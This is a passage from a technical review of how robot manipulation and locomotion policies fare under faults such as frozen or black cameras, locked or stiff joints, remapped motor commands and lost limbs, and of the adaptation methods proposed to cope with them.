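- sustained force, the share of episodes with a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row
- drops, the share of episodes in which a held object left the fingers and fell more than 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

The table compares black and frozen wrist cameras, with the fault present from the start.

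| Policy | Wrist image | Success | Sustained force | Excessive speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| π0.5 without proprioception | Black | 0.0% | 2.0% | 21.3% |
| π0.5 without proprioception | Frozen | 0.7% | 30.0% | 65.3% |
| GR00T | Black | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| GR00T | Frozen | 0.0% | 28.0% | 82.0% |
| GR00T without proprioception | Black | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
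| GR00T without proprioception | Frozen | 0.0% | 33.3% | 90.0% |

GR00T without proprioception gives the clearest comparison because it failed every episode with both the black and the frozen image, so every run lasted until the time limit and the arm had equally long to do damage. Sustained force occurred in a third of the episodes with the frozen image and in none with the black one. For π0.5 with proprioception, freezing also raised unwanted contact from 1.4 to 19.5 percent of steps, and the share of episodes in which objects were disturbed from 5.3 to 42.7 percent. The force figures are approximate because the simulator took readings only 20 times a second and included the robot's contact with itself.

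Freezing was more dangerous in some respects, but blackouts caused more drops when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed. Without proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7 percent of episodes with a black image and 6.7 percent with a frozen one, and GR00T did so in 42.7 and 6.7 percent. Under blackout, the policies alternated between commands to close and open the gripper, whereas a frozen image taken after closure keeps showing closed fingers. With proprioception, the drop rates for black and frozen images were only 4.0 and 2.0 percent for π0.5 and 6.7 and 4.0 percent for GR00T, differences small enough to be chance.

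Engineers choosing what a failing camera should send therefore face a trade-off. A black image is safer when the robot's hand is empty and near other objects, but it could cause a robot without proprioception to drop what it is holding.

### What joint readings can replace

Suh and colleagues removed selected things from one camera's images while leaving them physically in place, so the arm could still touch an object that the camera no longer showed. They found that proprioception helped most when the robot itself was missing from the images.

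With the arm and the gripper's palm erased from the scene camera's view, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7 percent of episodes without proprioception and 63.3 percent with it. With the whole robot erased from the wrist camera's view, it succeeded in 6.7 percent without proprioception and 49.3 percent with it. The joint readings gave the policy the position of its hand, which partly made up for not seeing it.

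Joint readings don't contain a block's position. When Suh and colleagues erased the objects from the wrist view, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7 percent of episodes with or without proprioception, and GR00T succeeded in none. The scene camera still showed the objects, but neither policy could use that view for the final approach. Erasing the objects from the scene view instead left success rates between 36.0 and 82.7 percent.

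This explains an apparent conflict with Cui and colleagues, who found that a badly corrupted pose report did not harm OpenVLA-OFT while its cameras worked. A working camera that shows the hand makes the pose report redundant, but the report becomes valuable once that view is lost. Similarly, the versions of π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception had similar success rates when their cameras were intact. X-VLA is an exception, because the noise harmed it even with working cameras. Neither study gave a policy a noisy pose report and a failed camera at the same time, when an error in the report should matter most.

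Proprioception raised π0.5's success by only 1.4 points when the scene camera was frozen, compared with 10.6 points when it was black. With the frozen camera, the policy received accurate joint readings alongside an old image that contradicted them, and it evidently did not learn to rely on the readings. When the wrist camera was frozen, proprioception even increased π0.5's unwanted contact, from 12.6 to 19.5 percent of steps. Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to variation between training runs.

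### Repairs that bring more contact

Suh and colleagues tried to make π0.5 work with a black camera by blacking out one camera in 20 percent of its training examples. Training with scene camera blackouts raised success with that camera black from 22.0 to 94.0 percent. Training a separate policy with wrist camera blackouts raised success with that camera black from 20.7 to 73.3 percent. The improvement did not carry over from one camera to the other. The policy trained with scene camera blackouts succeeded in only 14.3 percent of episodes with a black wrist camera.

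Training on black images helped somewhat with frozen ones. Scene-camera training raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7 to 53.0 percent, although results varied between two training runs, from 45.3 to 60.7 percent. For the wrist camera, success rose from 0.0 to 30.0 percent. GR00T gained almost nothing against a frozen wrist camera. Training π0.5 on out-of-date images did little, though it sounds like a more direct remedy. It raised success with a frozen scene camera to 7.3 percent at best when the fault was present from the start, and left success with a frozen wrist camera at zero.

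A higher success rate did not always mean safer movement. With a black wrist camera, π0.5 without proprioception failed every episode before blackout training and made unwanted contact with other objects in 0.4 percent of steps. After the training, it succeeded in 56.0 percent of episodes, but unwanted contact rose to 3.5 percent of steps, above the 2.3 percent with intact cameras. With a frozen wrist camera, the same training reduced excessive speed from 2.93 to 0.39 percent of steps but raised unwanted contact from 5.91 to 9.98 percent, and success stayed at zero.

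The other repair needs no training. When every pixel is zero, or an image is identical to the previous one, the software replaces the policy's internal representation of that image with an average computed from normal images. This removes the false information in a frozen image without guessing the true scene. For π0.5 with proprioception and a frozen scene camera, successes rose from 9 to 102 out of 150, and the share of episodes with disturbed objects fell by 15.3 percentage points.

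With a black scene camera, successes rose from 34 to 97, but the share of episodes with disturbed objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image makes the arm move less, which limits what it can knock over. The robot may instead treat the average image as a valid view and move more than its information justifies.

The effect of this repair depended on when the fault began. If the wrist camera went black from the start, the repair made almost no difference (35 successes before, 36 after). If the camera went black around the grasp, successes fell from 115 to 76, and if it froze there, they fell from 103 to 71. A test that introduced faults only at reset would not have shown these drops. The repair's trigger is also tailored to the simulated faults, since a hand over a real lens would rarely make every pixel exactly zero.

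### Trials on two real robots

Both groups tested their methods on physical arms. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of a WidowX arm putting a block in a bowl, then ran ten trials per condition, with any fault present from the start. With proprioception, the model succeeded in all ten trials with intact cameras, nine with a black scene camera, five with a frozen scene camera and none with a black or frozen wrist camera. Without proprioception, it failed all ten trials with a black scene camera and all ten with a frozen one.

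The difference between nine successes and none is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between nine and five could be due to chance. With ten trials, the 95 percent intervals run from about 60 to 98 percent for nine successes and from 24 to 76 percent for five. Two of the nine successful trials with a black scene camera involved contact with something other than the block, which never happened with intact cameras. With a black wrist camera, the policy failed with or without proprioception, but the joint readings kept the arm further from its mechanical limits. In the median trial, the closest any joint came to its limit was 0.167 radians (about 10 degrees) with proprioception and 0.007 radians (less than half a degree) without it. In simulation, frozen images tended to drive joints towards their limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm.

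Jiang and colleagues used an AgiBot G2, a robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.5 on 203 successful recordings of four tabletop tasks: putting a cube in a drawer, putting a cube in a bowl, putting a cup on a plate, and stacking cups. They ran ten trials of each task in each condition. MINT outperformed the base model whenever a camera was missing and did no worse with intact cameras. In one drawer trial, the head camera cut out at step 50, and the robot went on to grasp the cube, carry it, release it and close the drawer. The comparison lacked the matched control used in the simulation, so some or all of MINT's gain may come from extra training rather than from training with missing views.

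### Sensors that drift or fail without warning

MINT relies on a flag that marks the camera as missing, and Peri and colleagues assume that the sensor failure has already been detected. A drifting sensor produces no such signal, and its readings can stay plausible for a long time. Several recent simulation studies address drift, mostly with simpler controllers than VLAs.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model to find failed sensors. If a sensor's readings differ sharply from the model's predictions, the method shuts that sensor off and the policy relies on the others. In a simulated driving task with a stop sign, the method identified failed sensors and kept rewards high with up to five of them failing. It depends on having other sensors that provide what the task needs, which the robot arms above often lacked after losing the wrist view.

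Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, added networks that process sequences to reinforcement-learning policies, so that the policies could infer missing readings from earlier ones. They also proved a bound on how much reward such a policy is likely to lose when sensors fail. The bound is higher when the policy's actions change more sharply with its inputs and when the failures last longer.

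When a sensor drifts lastingly, the controller may have to relearn how its measurements relate to the system's true state. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested this in simulation by gradually changing that relation from step 300 onwards while keeping the physics the same. The paper's controller made limited corrections to its internal model as its prediction errors grew. A standard controller that plans with a fixed model kept missing its target because it acted on a biased estimate of the state.

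*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that retrains the policy while the robot is operating. It uses a group of networks that learn with some of their sensor readings hidden. When a joint sensor on a simulated running robot shifted, as it might after a hard impact, the robot could not move without further learning. After retraining, two versions of the policy recovered almost their original performance. Recovery was only partial when a sensor failed completely. The robot also has to avoid failing before it has learned enough, which is easier for a runner that has stopped than for an arm holding a block above a bowl.

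## Experiments with faulty joints and altered motor commands

When a joint seizes, the cameras and joint sensors still give accurate readings, but the arm no longer moves as commanded. A software error can have the same effect on an undamaged arm, for instance by reversing one direction of movement. No single image reveals either problem, so a policy can detect them only by comparing its commands with the motion that follows.

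### One bad joint at a time

Jo and colleagues tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's four standard task sets, with 2,000 episodes per condition. The simulated arm, a Franka Panda, has seven joints, numbered from 0 at the base to 6 at the hand. In each condition, one joint was faulty for the whole episode. It was locked, limited to a small part of its normal range, or subjected to greatly increased friction.

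π0.5 succeeded in 96.6 percent of episodes with an intact arm and in 48.4 percent on average with one joint locked. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95.8 to 42.3 percent under the same change. The table gives π0.5's success rate for each faulty joint.

| Faulty joint | Locked | 5% of normal range | 150 times normal friction | 300 times normal friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 85.5% | 69.4% | 60.5% |
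| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 81.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Average | 48.4% | 61.3% | 61.4% | 55.1% |

The average obscures large differences between joints. Joint 1 does most of the raising and lowering, and neither model completed any episodes with it locked. With joint 5 locked, π0.5 lost fewer than ten points. Jo and colleagues attribute these differences to how much of its range a joint uses in normal runs and how far the hand moves when that joint turns. Faults matter most in joints where both are large.

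In the second column, joint 2 could turn through only 5 percent of its normal range, yet π0.5 succeeded more than twice as often as with the joint locked. That range was not enough for joint 1, and success stayed at zero.

### Why friction matters to the argument

A locked joint puts some positions out of the arm's reach. If the block is in one of them, no policy could lift it, so the failure doesn't show a weakness in the policy. Friction makes a joint harder to turn but doesn't reduce its range, so if success falls, the policy is failing at something the arm can still do.

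In the clearest case, joint 1 had 150 times its normal friction, and π0.5 succeeded in 64.3 percent of episodes, 32 percentage points below its success rate with the intact arm. The joint was evidently still moving far enough for most tasks.

The case is weaker for joints 3 to 6. Success rates with added friction were within five points of those with the joints locked, and raising the friction from 150 to 300 times normal made little difference. The friction may have been so strong that these joints hardly moved, which would make the test nearly the same as locking them.

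Better evidence comes from *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which doubled the friction in every joint of an arm, using a different friction model. The success rate of Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, fell from 97.5 to 28.3 percent. A controller that corrected the policy's commands, without changing the policy or its plans, raised success on the same stiff arm to 73.3 percent, so most of the failures were avoidable.

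### Lifting the fault

Jo and colleagues tested whether a temporary fault still affects a robot arm's performance after the fault ends. They locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue with the arm working normally. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task.

They say the harm continued after the fault ended because the arm had by then drifted too far from a normal run for the policy to recover. Objects that the arm had knocked out of place might also have contributed.

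A repair or a motor restart may come too late for a robot to complete its task. The robot has to start correcting while the joint is still faulty, to keep the arm from drifting.

### Knowing which joint is faulty

Describing a hand's position and orientation takes six numbers, and the Panda has seven joints, so it can often reach the same pose with one joint locked by bending the others differently. At every step, constrained inverse kinematics finds the angles of the working joints that bring the hand closest to the pose the VLA commands.

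Jo and colleagues gave this method the identity of the faulty joint, which a real robot would have to work out. It still lowered π0.5's average success rate with a locked joint from 48.4 to 46.8 percent, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 42.3 to 39.4 percent. They argue that the method reduces the error of each step but does not account for earlier steps. Small remaining errors add up, and the rearranged joints bring the arm into postures the policy has not encountered.

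Geometric correction did help in *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026), which estimated from recent motion how well each joint was responding and shifted movement towards the responsive ones. On 28 LIBERO tasks, this raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with joint 2 locked from 24.8 to 32.9 percent, and its average across four other joints from 41.6 to 61.3 percent. However, it lowered success with a healthy arm from 91.4 to 81.6 percent. The two studies used different tasks and calculations, so the other study's negative result counts against only one form of geometric correction.

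### A learned correction

J-PARC, the add-on that Jo and colleagues propose, learns its corrections from pairs of runs. Both runs start from the same state, one with a healthy arm and one with a locked joint, and the healthy run supplies a reference path for the hand. Let $x_i$ be the hand's position in the faulty run and $x^{\text{ref}}_{i+1}$ the next point on the reference path. The movement command that J-PARC learns to produce is

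$$a^\star = \begin{cases} a^{\text{VLA}} & \text{if the hand is within 2 cm of } x^{\text{ref}}_{i+1}, \\ \alpha\,(x^{\text{ref}}_{i+1} - x_i) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a^{\text{VLA}}$ is the VLA's own command and $\alpha$ converts distance into command units. Near the path, J-PARC leaves the VLA alone. Further away, it steers the hand back. It never alters the commands for turning the hand or moving the gripper.

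A new run has no reference path, so two networks are used to predict the correction. The first uses the last six steps of joint motion to estimate which joint is faulty. The second predicts the correction from that estimate, the recent history and the VLA's planned actions. The only faults in the training data are locked joints, and joints 1 and 3 are excluded because the arm could rarely recover from faults there.

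With one joint locked, J-PARC raised average success from 48.4 to 55.2 percent for π0.5 and from 42.3 to 46.8 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. The gain for π0.5 was about a seventh of the drop caused by the fault. Gains were large when joint 2 (from 37.5 to 56.1 percent) or joint 0 (from 57.4 to 72.2 percent) was locked, but almost zero for joints 1 and 3. J-PARC also raised π0.5's success with 300 times normal friction from 55.1 to 59.2 percent, although its training had not included friction changes. Success with a healthy arm barely changed.

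On the five joints used in training, the full system raised π0.5's average from 66.7 to 76.2 percent. A version with no history and no estimate of the faulty joint reached 71.1 percent, so nearly half of the gain came from a correction that did not depend on recent evidence about the fault and therefore was not adaptation in the strict sense.

Jo and colleagues also tested J-PARC on a real WidowX arm moving a bowl. With joint 4 or joint 5 locked, π0.5 failed every trial on its own but succeeded in most with J-PARC. The team did not test the other joints because locking them made the task nearly impossible or put the hardware at risk.

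### Recognising a fault in a joint that never failed in training

Unlike J-PARC, the controller that Khoshnazar and colleagues built, also called CAPABLE, needs no healthy reference runs or labels for the faulty joint during training. It learns by reinforcement, from task success and from predicting how far each joint and the hand will move. Its correction to the VLA's command is at most a tenth of the largest command the arm accepts, but it can also turn the hand, which J-PARC's correction cannot do.

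One network processes the recent commands and motion of each joint in turn, using the same weights. If it learns the pattern of a stalled joint from joint 0, it can recognise that pattern in joint 2. CAPABLE then combines the seven results with the arm's geometry, which determines how each joint moves the hand in the current pose.

Khoshnazar and colleagues trained CAPABLE with locks on joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 and tested it with joint 2 locked. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 24.8 to 59.3 percent. A comparison controller of the same size, trained on the same data but reading all the joints together, reached 41.9 percent, and a version of CAPABLE without history reached 39.4 percent. As with J-PARC, a correction without memory accounts for a little under half of the gain, and the rest depends on how the arm has recently responded.

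The same study casts doubt on one of the zeros in the table above. On eight tasks with joint 1 locked, a version of CAPABLE that had never trained on faults in that joint succeeded in 56.2 percent of episodes. At least some tasks are therefore possible without the joint, unless it locked at a more favourable angle than in the tests by Jo and colleagues. So a success rate of zero for every controller in one study is weak evidence that a task is impossible.

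Khoshnazar and colleagues also locked joint 2 partway through the task, after 32, 64 or 96 control steps. The unassisted VLA averaged a 50.4 percent success rate, about twice its rate when the joint was locked from the start, and CAPABLE raised this to 72.4 percent. Progress made before the lock probably explains much of the difference between locking the joint mid-task and at the start, as in the camera tests, though the joint also stops at a different angle.

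CAPABLE recognized some faults better than others. It beat the comparison controller on friction (64.2 against 51.8 percent) and on damping, which resists motion more as the joint turns faster. It did slightly worse when the joint delivered only part of its normal effort (62.3 against 64.1 percent) and clearly worse when the joint had a restricted range (48.2 against 54.7 percent). Such a joint moves normally until it reaches its limit, so until then its history can look like a healthy joint's.

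CAPABLE completed 24 of 30 trials on a real Panda arm with software locks, while the comparison controller completed 13. The difference is significant when all three tasks are combined, but not for any single task.

### The same command with a different meaning

VLAs commonly output numbers on a standard scale, and software converts them into physical movements using a separate record of the range of movements in the training data. Suppose one record runs from −1 to 1 cm and another from −2 to 2 cm. An output three quarters of the way along the scale moves the hand 0.5 cm with the first record and 1 cm with the second. Loading the wrong record therefore changes how far the robot moves, even when the model's output is the same.

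Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, tested the effect of this mistake by replaying recorded demonstrations in LIBERO with the record from a related dataset. Successes fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28 on one set of tasks, and from 26 of 26 to none on another. No policy reacted to the results during these replays, and one that received new images might correct some of the error. The drop shows that the mistake is serious, but it does not measure how often a working VLA would fail.

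A mistake in scale changes how far the hand moves. A reversed sign changes its direction, and feedback then makes matters worse. Say the block is 10 cm to the right of the hand, and the policy always commands a movement of half the remaining distance. The remaining distance after each step is

$$10 \to 5 \to 2.5 \to 1.25 \text{ cm}.$$

If the left-right axis is reversed, the hand first moves 5 cm to the left, which leaves it 15 cm from the block. The policy receives the new position correctly and commands a larger movement to the right, which the arm again carries out to the left:

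$$10 \to 15 \to 22.5 \to 33.75 \text{ cm}.$$

More frequent images would only drive the hand away sooner. If the commands were instead half as strong as intended, the distances would be 10, 7.5, 5.6 and 4.2 cm, and the hand would still reach the target, though more slowly.

### Hiding the meaning of commands

*ActionShift* (Attri, July 2026) introduced a benchmark for altered motor commands. The arm and the objects behave normally, but a hidden layer between the policy and the controller can swap axes, reverse signs, change the scale of commands or delay them by up to four steps. It can also invert the gripper, change the frame of reference, or treat a command as a target position instead of a change in position. Several of these alterations apply at once, from the start of the episode. The four simulated tasks are picking up, pushing, pulling and stacking cubes, and the policies receive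 exact positions instead of images.

With a correct description of the hidden layer, a policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 99.5 to 100 percent of picking and pushing episodes with no delay. Without a description or any means of adapting, it succeeded in at most 0.3 percent. A policy trained by imitation started lower, at 58 to 67 percent, and also fell to about 0.3 percent, so the drop evidently does not depend on how the policy was trained.

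Attri's remedy leaves the policy as it is and adds a translator. Before the task begins, the arm makes up to six small test movements without using the gripper. The translator holds a list of nine possible mappings and updates the probability of each one according to how well it predicted the result:

$$P(\text{mapping} \mid \text{motion}) \propto P(\text{motion} \mid \text{mapping}) \, P(\text{mapping}).$$

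If a command to move right sends the hand left, every mapping on the list that predicts a rightward movement becomes much less likely. The translator then converts the policy's commands using the most probable mapping. For the reversed axis above, it would send "5 cm left" whenever the policy commanded "5 cm right", and the hand would reach the block.

Choosing each test movement to rule out as many mappings as possible gave a success rate of 98.7 percent on the picking task. A translator that made no test movements still reached 92.9 percent, because the ordinary movements of the task also provided a lot of information about the mapping. Another version stopped testing once all the remaining candidate mappings would lead to nearly the same action. It did just as well with about three test movements instead of six. The test movements carry little risk in this task because the hand is still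 empty.

### Picking from a list and finding out unaided

A list of nine mappings makes the problem far easier than it sounds. If six command channels can each drive any of six axes in either direction, there are 46,080 possible arrangements, not counting differences in scale or delay. The translator with the list has to distinguish only nine. It also succeeded in 97.5 percent of picking episodes with combinations reserved for testing, but these were presumably on the list too, since Attri used the same list throughout.

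The table shows how success on the picking task depended on what the controller had to start with.

| Information available | Success |
|---|---|
| The true mapping (the oracle) | 100.0% |
| A list of nine mappings, with chosen test movements | 98.7% |
| A list of nine mappings, without test movements | 92.9% |
| The rules for building a mapping, but no list | 45.8% |
| Training examples only | 0.0% |

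In the fourth row, the controller has the information that axes can swap and signs can reverse, but not which combinations occur. Adding a sensor reading of the fingers, so that the controller could detect an inverted gripper, raised success from 45.8 to 71.5 percent. The controller performed especially poorly with mappings that turn every command into a target position, because a brief test movement reveals little about them. Holding each test command for longer raised success with these mappings from 0 to 79.0 percent on the picking task.

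The experiment in the last row comes closest to discovery. Attri trained networks to infer the mapping from commands and motion, much as earlier work had inferred friction or payload. The basic version identified which channel drove which axis only 29 percent of the time, and it guessed signs no better than chance. Giving the networks more history or test movements did not help much, and success never exceeded 1.5 percent. Attri attributes this to a lack of measurements, since six short test movements provide at most six independent ones, while a mapping with possible delays has twelve unknown directions.

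This is good evidence that recognising a listed change and discovering an unlisted one are different abilities, and that a high score on the first should not be taken as proof of the second. It is weaker evidence that robots can't discover unlisted changes, because the failures come from a few networks in one simulation and each figure in the comparison is based on only two hidden mappings.

### Why the oracle fails under delay

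Even the oracle did badly when commands were delayed by two to four steps. It can translate commands perfectly but has no way to remove the delay. It succeeded in 2.7 percent of picking episodes, 15.3 percent of pushing episodes, 32.2 percent of pulling episodes and no stacking episodes.

A two-step delay in carrying out commands makes the policy from the reversed-axis example overshoot. The hand again starts 10 cm from the block, and the policy commands half the remaining distance at each step. The hand is still 10 cm away when the policy issues its first three commands, so each is for 5 cm. The first two bring the hand to the block, and the third carries it 5 cm past. The fourth, which the policy issued when the hand was still 5 cm short, adds another 2.5 cm, so the hand ends up 7.5 cm beyond the block before it turns back.

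To handle this, a policy must account for commands that have been sent but not yet carried out. Attri trained a new policy whose input includes the last four commands, with random delays during training. Given the true mapping, it succeeded in 52.8 percent of delayed picking episodes and 41.5 percent of pushing episodes. When it also had to identify the mapping from the list, it succeeded in 36.0 and 38.7 percent. These are large improvements, but about half of the episodes still fail even when the policy has all the information it needs.

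An oracle of this kind measures how well one fixed policy performs with perfect information about the change. It is therefore not an upper limit on performance, and a policy designed for delay can beat it by a wide margin.

### Learning what each action does

Attri's networks had to work out a mapping for a policy that had learned fixed meanings for its commands. Zeng, Weihs and colleagues (2023) avoided fixed meanings in an earlier study, *Moving Forward by Moving Backward*. They trained a simulated mobile robot to find a location or an object by choosing among 16 actions, such as moving 25 cm or turning 30 degrees.

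At the start of each episode, the policy has no information about what its actions do, except for the action that ends the episode. After each action, a network compares the images from before and after and updates a short numerical description of that action's effect. The policy chooses among these descriptions, regardless of how the actions are numbered. If the action that used to turn the robot 30 degrees now turns it 120, the policy can use it for 120-degree turns.

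During training, movements were off by at most 5 cm and turns by at most 15 degrees. Zeng and colleagues then tested much larger errors and disabled all the partial turns in one direction. Using the new method, the robot reached its target location in 96.0 percent of episodes with left turns disabled and 98.0 percent with right turns disabled. The best of four other methods reached 29.2 percent. One of the four was a version of RMA trained only on the small errors. When the robot had to find an object instead of a location, the new method's success rates were lower, at 31.2 and 38.8 percent, but still higher than those of the other methods.

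The robot learned about broken actions more slowly than its success suggests. With left turns disabled, it tried disabled actions an average of 27.8 times per episode while navigating to a location, compared with 83 or more for the other methods. A wheeled robot can usually tolerate a turn that does nothing. In 20 trials on a real robot with errors added to its commands, the method succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for an ordinary policy trained with the same small errors.

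### Later work on action effects

*Reflective VLA* (Lian, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to robot arms. It gives a vision-language-action model up to seven records from the current episode, each holding an observation, the actions that followed and the observation afterwards. The tests included a hidden offset between commanded and actual hand movements. A matched version of π0.5 without history succeeded in 55.2 percent of episodes. Adding past observations left this at 55.0 percent, and adding past actions as well raised it to 57.4 percent. Success reached 61.3 percent only when each record also included the observation after the actions. The gain is modest, but the comparison is useful because it separates the effect of having a memory from the effect of having evidence about what the commands did.

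In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) add a small set of weights to a vision-language-action model (VLA) and adjust them while the robot works. If the VLA commands a 2 cm movement and the hand moves 1.5 cm, the method trains it to command 2.5 cm in that situation next time. The simulated tests include worn gears, flexible joints and errors in compensating for the arm's weight. In two of the seven scenarios, the fault grows steadily during the episode. On two real Piper arms with different histories of use, the method raised the average success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

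Learning from every error has a drawback, since some errors are random and will not recur. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by keeping "nothing has changed" as a live possibility. After each action chunk, RoboAda works out which command $\nu$ would have produced the observed motion on a healthy robot, and compares it with the command $x$ that the arm received. For each direction of movement, it weighs three explanations: the robot is unchanged, its response depends on its state (as when it picks up something heavy), or it follows

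$$\nu = ax + b.$$

If the last explanation is right, the command needed to produce a planned movement $p$ is $x = (p - b)/a$. An arm that moves half as far as commanded has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, so a planned movement of 2 cm needs a command of 4 cm. RoboAda makes smaller corrections when its uncertainty is higher. When the errors were purely random, a version that always used this formula lowered Cosmos Policy's success rate from 58.9 to 50.9 percent, while the full method raised it to 62.8 percent.

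With RoboAda, average success across five policies and eleven hidden changes rose from 27.8 to 62.9 percent. The changes included weakened joints, delays, unseen loads and a drop in the size of movements partway through the episode. On changes that fit the formula or involve a fixed delay, Cosmos Policy went from 29.2 to 77.9 percent, close to the 82.9 percent of an oracle given the true values. RoboAda falls between Attri's list and unaided discovery because it has the general form of the change in advance but must find the values. The eleven changes do not include swapped or permanently reversed axes, so RoboAda's success does not contradict the failures in ActionShift.

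Work on mobile robots has also continued, mostly with methods that retrain the robot while it operates. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) simulates a rover whose front-right wheel can neither steer nor turn, a spacecraft that loses three of its twelve thrusters, and a screwdriver with a bent mounting. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) starts retraining when a world model's prediction errors rise. Its tests include a four-legged robot with one weakened leg and a real car whose rear tyres lose grip. The car's policy learned to drive slightly slower to avoid slipping, and earned slightly less reward than before.

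## Legged robots tested with locked, weakened or missing limbs

A robot arm with a locked joint can usually stop and hold still, but a walking robot that doesn't respond to a locked knee may fall within a few steps. The walker's task is easier in another way, because it usually only has to keep moving in a given direction, and several different gaits may achieve this. Two older studies introduced ideas that recent controllers still use: preparing for damage in simulation and working out from recent motion how the body now responds.

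### Searching a store of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large store of gaits before damaging it. Each gait consists of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joints' swings. Trying combinations of 36 numbers on a damaged robot would take far too long, so they sorted the gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. They divided this share into five levels for each of the six legs, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible patterns. Using a simulation of the intact robot, they searched for the fastest gait of each pattern and found one for about 13,000 of them.

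When the robot's speed drops, it repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a stored gait, favouring those with a high predicted speed but also trying some whose speed is uncertain.
2. It walks with that gait and measures its speed with an onboard depth camera.
3. It corrects its predictions for that gait and for others with similar patterns.
4. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90 percent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

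The third step makes the search fast. If a leg is missing, one failed gait that relies on that leg lowers the predictions for thousands of similar gaits. The robot soon turns to gaits that hardly use the leg, although it has no information about which part is damaged.

The table compares the gaits found this way with a standard hand-designed gait, giving median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by search |
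|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With one leg missing, the robot walked at about two thirds of its intact speed. For the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Cully and colleagues ran 40 physical tests per condition, many more than in the later studies of real damaged walkers described below.

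With this method, the robot spends about a minute trying gaits that mostly fail, needs a way to measure its own speed, and must have a gait in its store that suits the damage. Later work tried to reduce these drawbacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor that learns a model of the damaged robot as it goes and uses the model to plan its next moves, so nobody has to reset the robot between trials. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, shrank the store to ten policies trained to move in different ways. A simulated robot with a broken joint or failed sensor tries each policy for several episodes and keeps the best.

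Most recent work on four-legged robots has replaced the search with training that exposes the policy to faults, as You, Shamsi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation*.

### Updating a model after losing a leg

A robot can also adapt without stopping to try out gaits. In Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues' *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the robot has a network that predicts its next state from its current state and action. A planner uses these predictions to compare many sequences of actions, and the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence. If a leg comes off, the predictions become wrong, which makes the plans wrong too.

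The remedy is to correct the network before every action, using the last $M$ time steps:

$$\theta' = \theta + \psi \, \nabla_\theta \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1} \log \hat{p}_\theta(s_{m+1} \mid s_m, a_m).$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\psi$ for the size of the correction, and $\hat{p}_\theta$ for the probability the network assigned to what happened next. The correction moves the weights towards values that would have predicted the recent motion better. An ordinary network would need many corrections and a lot of data. Nagabandi and colleagues chose the starting weights so that a small correction from a short stretch of motion improves predictions for the steps that follow. This is meta-learning, which means training a system to learn quickly. After each action, the weights return to $\theta$ and the process repeats.

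The physical robot was a small six-legged machine with one motor driving the three legs on each side. Its training data came from about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf) and included no missing legs. With a leg removed, the robot still followed a set path, and did so much better than with a model that never updated or one that updated in the same way but had not been trained for it. Updating on recent data was therefore not enough without suitable starting weights. On the three training surfaces, adapting made no consistent difference.

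In simulation, one leg of a four-legged robot failed mid-run. The adaptive model earned more reward than an oracle model that had unlimited data from the test conditions but did not adapt during the run, so the oracle was not an upper limit, as with Attri's delayed commands.

Some later work continued to use meta-learning. *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (2020) applied it to the policy itself, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021) added a way to recognise conditions that the robot had already encountered. Like RMA, most of the newest walking controllers use a fixed policy whose input includes a record of recent motion, and they neither update weights nor plan.

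### Training on generated bodies

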